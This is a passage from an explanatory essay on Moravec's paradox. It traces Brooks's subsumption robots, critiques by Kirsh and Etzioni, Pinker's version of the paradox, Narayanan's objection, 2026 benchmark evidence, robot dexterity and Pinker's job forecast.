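Brooks builds simple robots using the subsumption architecture. The designer builds the control system in layers, each of which connects sensing to action and can run without the layers above it. Once a layer works, the designer leaves it unchanged and adds another on top.

His first robot, Allen, had sonar to measure distances and a way of tracking its own movement. It had three layers:

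1. **Avoid obstacles.** Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object that returned it. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so an object half as far away pushes four times as hard. The program adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, the robot moves in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
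2. **Wander.** About every 10 seconds this layer picks a random direction. It combines that direction with the pushes from the first layer and sends the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command. The stopping reflex carries on as before.
3. **Head for distant places.** This layer uses the sonar to find somewhere far off and sets a course for it, which replaces the random direction. The pushes from obstacles still bend the course, so the layer checks how far the robot has actually moved and corrects for the difference.

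A higher layer takes control by interrupting a lower layer's signal. Each layer is a network of small units joined by wires, and each unit has a few internal states that change when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The designer attaches a new wire to an existing one. When a message comes down the new wire, it blocks the original signal and takes its place, and the receiving unit handles it as if it had come from the usual source. In the 1990 version the block lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's signal gets through again and the robot goes back to wandering.

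Brooks's robot Allen seems to pick a destination and steer around people on the way, but no part of it contains a plan of the route or a list of the objects in the room.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert had an arm, 30 infrared sensors and a laser system for measuring the shape of objects in front of it. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander through offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. It followed walls, recognized can-like shapes as it went and used 15 separate behaviors to search with the arm and pick up a can.

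Those behaviors didn't send each other messages. The laser system drove the robot until the arm was in front of a can. The arm's units monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would pull back with it as if the robot had found the can itself.

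Brooks presented this as an advantage, because the robot could exploit a lucky accident and had no expectations to revise when things changed. His account shows that Herbert could collect cans, but he didn't report how often it completed the whole job. The design also implies some failures. Herbert's hand would close on a pen, since it closes on anything between its fingers. And because its units exchange no messages, the robot couldn't note a second can on the desk and come back for it later.

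### Where Brooks went beyond Moravec

Brooks concluded that researchers should build complete, simple robots first, test them in ordinary rooms, and add abilities one at a time. Moravec wanted to add a reasoning program later, but Brooks doubted that a robot needed the central store of representations that such a program would work on.

His robots also tested the argument about computing power, since they used very little of it. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with one-bit sensors, used a single chip with 256 logic gates to avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects. Herbert's laser system produced 256 by 32 measurements a second, and four small processors could each run about 30 instructions per measurement. That is roughly a million instructions a second, or 1 MIPS, whereas Moravec estimated the work of the retina alone at 1,000 MIPS.

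These numbers show that a robot can move sensibly through a cluttered office with the kind of computing power that Moravec blamed for the Cart's five-hour crossings, if its builders accept a much narrower kind of vision. They don't refute Moravec, because he was estimating what it takes to match human vision, while Herbert only had to find things shaped like soda cans.

### Kirsh on tasks that need concepts

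Kirsh opens by asking whether 97% of human activity needs no concepts, a claim he attributes to Brooks. He defines a concept as the ability to recognize a property that different things share and to combine it with other properties in thought. For example, someone who has the concept "red" understands that apples and paint can both be red.

He conceded a good deal. In a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, the player needs a well-trained eye but hardly any reasoning, because the gap shows whether a piece fits and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh thought Brooks's method could work wherever the surroundings contain enough clues of this sort. He listed five kinds of activity where they don't:

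- dealing with other people, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- following advice or a new recipe, which someone else has stated from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity, such as much of language and music

Making tea combines several of these. A simple control system might pour and stir, but first somebody has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits the guests will need, and how to arrange them on the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlor. What is visible around the teapot isn't enough to settle either question.

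His sharpest example concerns picking up cola cans, Herbert's specialty. A robot that finds the cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circular surface has learned nothing that helps it recognize coffee cups. The builder can add another layer for cups, and another for the next object, but the robot still lacks a description general enough to cover both cans and cups. Kirsh made a similar point about recovery from failure. A radio repairman whose usual fixes don't work can reason about the cause, whereas a robot with a short list of responses can only try each one.

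Kirsh also noticed that the dispute was partly about the meaning of "representation". Signals inside Brooks's robots varied with edges and movements in the world, and if that is enough to make them representations, the robots had many. Brooks rejected symbols that a central system could combine and reason about.

Brooks's laboratory soon moved some way toward his critics' position. Its robot Toto, which the 1990 paper also describes, built a map. Whenever Toto recognized a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of its units became the marker for that place and linked itself to the markers of neighboring places. To reach a goal, the robot spread a signal outward from the goal's marker through these links. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks then reported robots that used representations, plans and goals without the traditional central model. This answers the charge that such robots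 can't remember where they have been, but it doesn't help with the tea tray, which requires thinking about arrangements that don't exist yet.

### Etzioni's robots without bodies

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Brooks that AI researchers should build complete agents in real environments, but denied that these agents needed bodies. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. He proposed "softbots", software robots that work in an operating system or a database. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Weld described a softbot that used internet search programs as its senses and commands for sending mail and moving files as its hands.

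Etzioni's reasons were mostly practical. Software is cheap, and experiments on it are easy to repeat. Researchers who work with robots get drawn into the mechanics of seeing and moving, which he considered peripheral. Building a softbot still raised problems that the blocks world had left out, such as how to plan with incomplete information and how to act before the plan is finished.

Brooks's chair argument partly answers Etzioni. A file already has a name, a size and an owner because the operating system's designers did the abstraction. A softbot that finds the right file has skipped the step Brooks considered hardest. But that matters only if the step is essential to intelligence, which Etzioni denied. Large language models later provided much better evidence for Etzioni's view.

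### From insects to human hands

Brooks's program did best with robots that had modest jobs. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground with no central model of its own body. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, at first had no map and covered a floor by wandering, following walls and turning away from obstacles. Later models used maps to clean in orderly rows.

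In 1992 Brooks's group began to build Cog, a humanoid, rather than continuing up the evolutionary ladder one animal at a time. Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, planned to give it vision, hearing and skillful hands, and to have it learn abstract tasks by building on bodily experience. They also planned to use the "newly available levels of computational resources" that Moravec had been waiting for. Brooks later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer factory robots before it closed in 2018.

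Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticized the plans of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that robots could replace people in manual work within decades.

The argument resembles the one about the chair. Systems that learn from huge amounts of data had succeeded with speech, images and language, but in each case, he writes, people had first worked out how to capture the signal and put it into a suitable form. Telephone engineers had learned which parts of a voice a listener needs, and writing had broken language into pieces. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

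Brooks uses studies of the human hand to show how much video leaves out. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She still succeeds, so the demonstration shows that touch makes the task much easier, not that the task is impossible without it. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down a job, Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

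Two passages are hard to reconcile with his earlier views. He admits that language models became fluent with none of the grounding in real-world experience that he and other researchers had expected them to need. This conflicts with the physical grounding hypothesis, unless one argues that the people who wrote the text supplied the grounding. He also criticizes robot learning for linking sensor readings directly to the next action. He writes that people handling things seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He had built his own robots on such direct links in the 1980s, although he now suggests that the plan might be a simple state machine, the component from which he made Allen.

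Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He predicts that within fifteen years there will be plenty of machines called humanoids, many with wheels and two-fingered grippers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks said investors in humanoids were wasting their money. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) includes humanoid robots among the subjects on which he will grade his own forecasts every New Year's Day.

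## Steven Pinker's version and how the saying has held up

Steven Pinker's version of the paradox appears in *The Language Instinct* (1994), a popular book arguing that the capacity for language is inborn, where it introduces a chapter on how people understand sentences. Unlike Minsky, Moravec and Brooks, who all wrote about robots they had worked on, Pinker is a psychologist who studies language.

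Pinker begins with the old fear that machines will outsmart their makers or take their jobs. He recalls that early computers proved theorems and played respectable chess, and later ones beat most experts at choosing treatments for bacterial infections. Only the easy tasks seemed to be left, yet nobody could buy a household robot. He draws one main conclusion from the field's thirty-five years of work: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

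Pinker lists four things a four-year-old can do: recognize a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room and answer a question. Factory robots are not counterexamples, he writes, because welding and spray-painting didn't require them to see or hold anything. He suggests stumping an AI system by asking it whether zebras wear underwear, or whether Susan's head goes with her when she goes to the store.

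Pinker then predicts that the new machines will threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks are "secure in their jobs for decades to come."

Moravec had compared particular tasks, such as checkers, with the skills of a one-year-old. Pinker turned the comparison into a general rule about hard and easy problems. He also added language to the child's skills, so he needed an older child for the comparison, since a one-year-old can barely talk. Brooks had instead grouped language with reasoning, among the easier problems. Pinker is closest to Minsky, whose examples included a child who understands why Janet offers Bill a lollipop for his ball.

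### Why sentences were hard for computers

Pinker calls understanding a sentence one of the "hard easy problems", and most of the chapter explains why. The first step is parsing, or working out which words belong together. In "The dog likes ice cream", the word "the" has to begin a noun phrase, so the listener expects a noun. "Dog" completes the phrase, and the sentence now needs a verb phrase, which "likes" begins and "ice cream" finishes.

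A program can do this with a small grammar and a short dictionary, but it may find dozens of possible structures for an ordinary sentence where a person notices one. People choose partly using what they know about the world, as the psychologists John Trueswell, Michael Tanenhaus and Susan Garnsey found by tracking readers' eyes. In "The defendant examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable", readers lingered on "by", because up to that point the defendant could have been examining something. When the sentence began with "The evidence" instead, they paused little, since evidence can't examine anything.

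No programmer can list in advance all the facts of this kind that a listener might need, so conversation is an open domain. Even a correct parse may not be enough to understand what people are saying. Pinker quotes part of the Watergate tapes, in which President Nixon and two aides discuss hush money in fragments that are almost impossible to follow without knowing the background.

Pinker also warned that people give computers too much credit for understanding. In a then-recent contest for the Loebner Prize, which rewards programs that pass for human in conversation, about half the judges mistook the winning program for a person. The rules had forbidden "trickery or guile", including questions about zebras and underwear. The programmer had also picked "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so the program's non sequiturs seemed to fit. The program used an updated version of a 1965 technique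 that picks out key words and returns stock replies.

Pinker mentions in passing that AT&T and IBM were counting how often words occurred together in millions of words of news text. He thought such counts could help a parser but were not enough for understanding. Modern language models can answer all his test questions. They are distantly related to the word-counting work because they learn by predicting the next piece of text, but they use neural networks rather than tables of counts.

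### How the paradox got its name

It is not clear who first used the name "Moravec's paradox". Neither Moravec's famous passage nor Pinker's uses it. An early example is *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010), which treats the name as already established. The paper merges the different versions, crediting Moravec, Brooks and Minsky with devising the paradox together in the 1980s, and shortens Moravec's quotation by leaving out the words "in solving problems".

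In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among common mistakes about AI. Her examples of the hardest tasks for machines are making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation. She says complex mathematics, chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages have proved easier. She explains the pattern with both Minsky's remark about awareness and Moravec's about evolution, although the two are separate arguments.

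Mitchell objected to the habit of judging difficulty by human standards. When researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", she asked for whom it was challenging. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, which is easier than Go for people but was much harder for machines. She also criticized a 2016 rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She thought this vastly underestimated unconscious perception and thought.

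Her list dated quickly, as chatbots could carry on a conversation within a few years. Translation had already moved from hard to easy by the time she wrote, since a program that translates well has to deal with the ambiguities that Pinker described. If people call a skill hard until machines acquire it and easy afterward, no advance can count against the general rule.

### Narayanan's objection to the general rule

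In January 2026 Narayanan argued that nobody had ever tested that rule. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The difficulty lies in choosing the sample. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he sorts tasks into four groups, with examples like these:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
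| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, and nobody remarks on them. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hopeless for both. They are interested in soccer, which is hard for computers, because people show that it can be done, and in web search, which is hard for people, because it is so useful. A researcher who considers only the tasks the field discusses will therefore see an inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers, whether or not one exists among tasks in general.

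A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of the four groups contains 100 tasks, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines or the reverse, but only 10 from each of the other two groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

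This objection is a serious problem for Pinker's slogan, which is about all hard and easy problems. It is much less of a problem for Moravec's sentence in *Mind Children*, because he compared specific abilities there, and the Stanford Cart was slow regardless of which other tasks anyone had in mind. The objection does apply to Moravec's generalizations, such as his 1978 claim about whatever people do most naturally.

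Several studies from 2026 come close to the test Narayanan wanted, although each covers a narrow range of tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models that can interpret pictures six tests designed for children. Tests that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models, and the match was generally closer for larger and better models. The main exceptions were vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly.

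*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measured how well AI agents complete long office tasks on a computer. Of the models it compared by task length, the two strongest finished 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None finished any that would take more than 163 minutes. This also goes against the slogan, though a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake.

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) provides the most informative result. It measured the difficulty of 100 puzzles for people by the time they took to reach a correct answer, and for models by the amount of text they generated while reasoning. Within one type of puzzle, such as mazes, people and models tended to find the same ones harder. Across all the puzzles, however, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Arithmetic was the hardest type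 for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

The overall result therefore depends on which types of puzzle the researchers include, which is Narayanan's point. But the exceptions follow a pattern. Mazes and mental rotation are both spatial, and arithmetic involves applying rules to symbols, so the puzzles give some support to a narrower claim like Moravec's.

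People now apply the name more loosely. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether language models can work out what other people believe or want. On most tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. On a few tasks, the experts always agreed but the models scored below 30%, and the paper cites these as evidence of Moravec's paradox. None of the tasks involves seeing or moving, and the paper applies the label only to the few that fit it.

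### Pinker's four-year-old in 2026

Machines can now do two of the four things on Pinker's list. Phones unlock by recognizing their owner's face, and chatbots answer questions on almost any subject.

A four-year-old's eyesight involves much more than recognizing faces, though. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 puzzles, or 10.6%, and none of the six counted the loops correctly even once. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date. The puzzles also come from just one of Narayanan's four groups, because people find them trivial and models nearly always fail them. Still, these models did well on reasoning and programming tests, so the gap between reasoning and seeing had not closed by the middle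 of 2026.

Walking across a room is no longer very hard for robots. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) treats folding a single towel as harder for them than doing backflips or outsprinting Usain Bolt.

Progress has been slower in handling objects, of which lifting a pencil is the simplest case. DeGeurin describes a trial by the French company Gobano Robotics in an industrial laundry, where a robot spent 18 hours picking white towels out of a heap with its pincers and folding them. It succeeded 99.5% of the time and could detect and correct its mistakes, but it worked at 68% of a person's speed.

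Folding a towel is harder than picking up a pencil, because a towel has no fixed shape and its edges may be hidden in the heap. The trial is therefore evidence against any claim that machines can't have such skills. But Gobano built the robot for this one job and gave it only one kind of object, whereas a child who can lift a pencil can also lift many other things, such as a spoon or a sock.

Robots meant for the home have to cope with that variety. LG and Weave Robotics already sell humanoids that do laundry and other tasks, so Pinker's remark about household robots is out of date. DeGeurin considers them products for early adopters, and reports that another home robot, Neo, does chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. This is consistent with Brooks's view that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

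### The hard problems

The other half of Pinker's slogan was not really true when he wrote it. Computers could prove simple theorems and do calculus exercises, but they were far from able to solve the problems that mathematicians considered hard.

That changed in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. A day later, the models' proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, was proved, again with AI.

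Narayanan wrote in January that AI reasoning was "still very much unsolved" in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. He suggested that progress might depend on verifiers, ways to get quick and accurate feedback on whether an answer is right. A chess program gets this feedback from the rules of the game, but no one can immediately judge millions of legal arguments for a program.

The proofs are evidence against the broad form of his doubt, because finding a proof of this kind is research. They fit his suggestion about verifiers quite well, since a computer can check a finished proof as reliably as it can check a chess move, even though nobody can list beforehand the ideas the proof will need. Nobody can list the ideas a legal argument will need either, but people can also disagree about whether the finished argument is good, so success in mathematics doesn't necessarily carry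 over to law.

Narayanan also wrote that the paradox has no predictive power. The researcher Ege Erdil had already used it to make predictions in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

Erdil reasoned that people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best people are at it than the typical person. Natural selection narrows such differences in old and valuable skills, so nearly everyone walks well and walking seems easy. But one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil inferred that the wider the gap between the best and the typical person after equal training, the sooner machines should be able to do the task.

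Erdil's forecast for mathematics has done well, but it is only moderate evidence for the paradox because he also took into account how much training data each task offers. AI companies have also put great effort into mathematics and programming, so the order of progress partly reflects what they chose to work on. Early success does not mean that the problems were easy in an absolute sense, since the machines that solved them used vastly more computing power than Slagle's calculus program.

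### The job forecast

All six occupations Pinker named still exist. He was right that gardeners and cooks would be secure for decades. Thirty-two years after his prediction, robots still do poorly at handling varied objects in changing surroundings, which both jobs require.

Receptionists are different because much of their work is answering questions, which was a good reason to think their jobs safe in 1994 but no longer is. Erdil usefully distinguishes work that people do in person from work that demands dexterity. His examples, teachers and pharmacists, usually have to be present but don't need especially skillful hands, and the same is true of most receptionists.

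The three occupations that Pinker thought were in danger have little in common beyond requiring education. Stock analysts try to judge what companies are worth, and Narayanan lists predicting stock prices among the tasks that are hard for both people and machines. Erdil expects people to stay in senior management for social and legal reasons, even where AI could do much of the work. Those reasons seem at least as strong for parole board members, who have the legal authority to decide whether to release a prisoner.

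Later attempts to predict which jobs are exposed to AI use more than the paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) combines four factors for the US labor market: how much people differ in their performance, which stands in for Moravec's evolutionary argument; how much training data there is; how much the work depends on knowledge that people can't easily put into words; and how efficiently the brain performs the task compared with an algorithm.

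Even an accurate measure of what machines can do would not be enough to predict when they will replace people. Narayanan points out that factories took about 40 years to switch from steam to electric power, and that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years before they became common enough for people to propose banning them.
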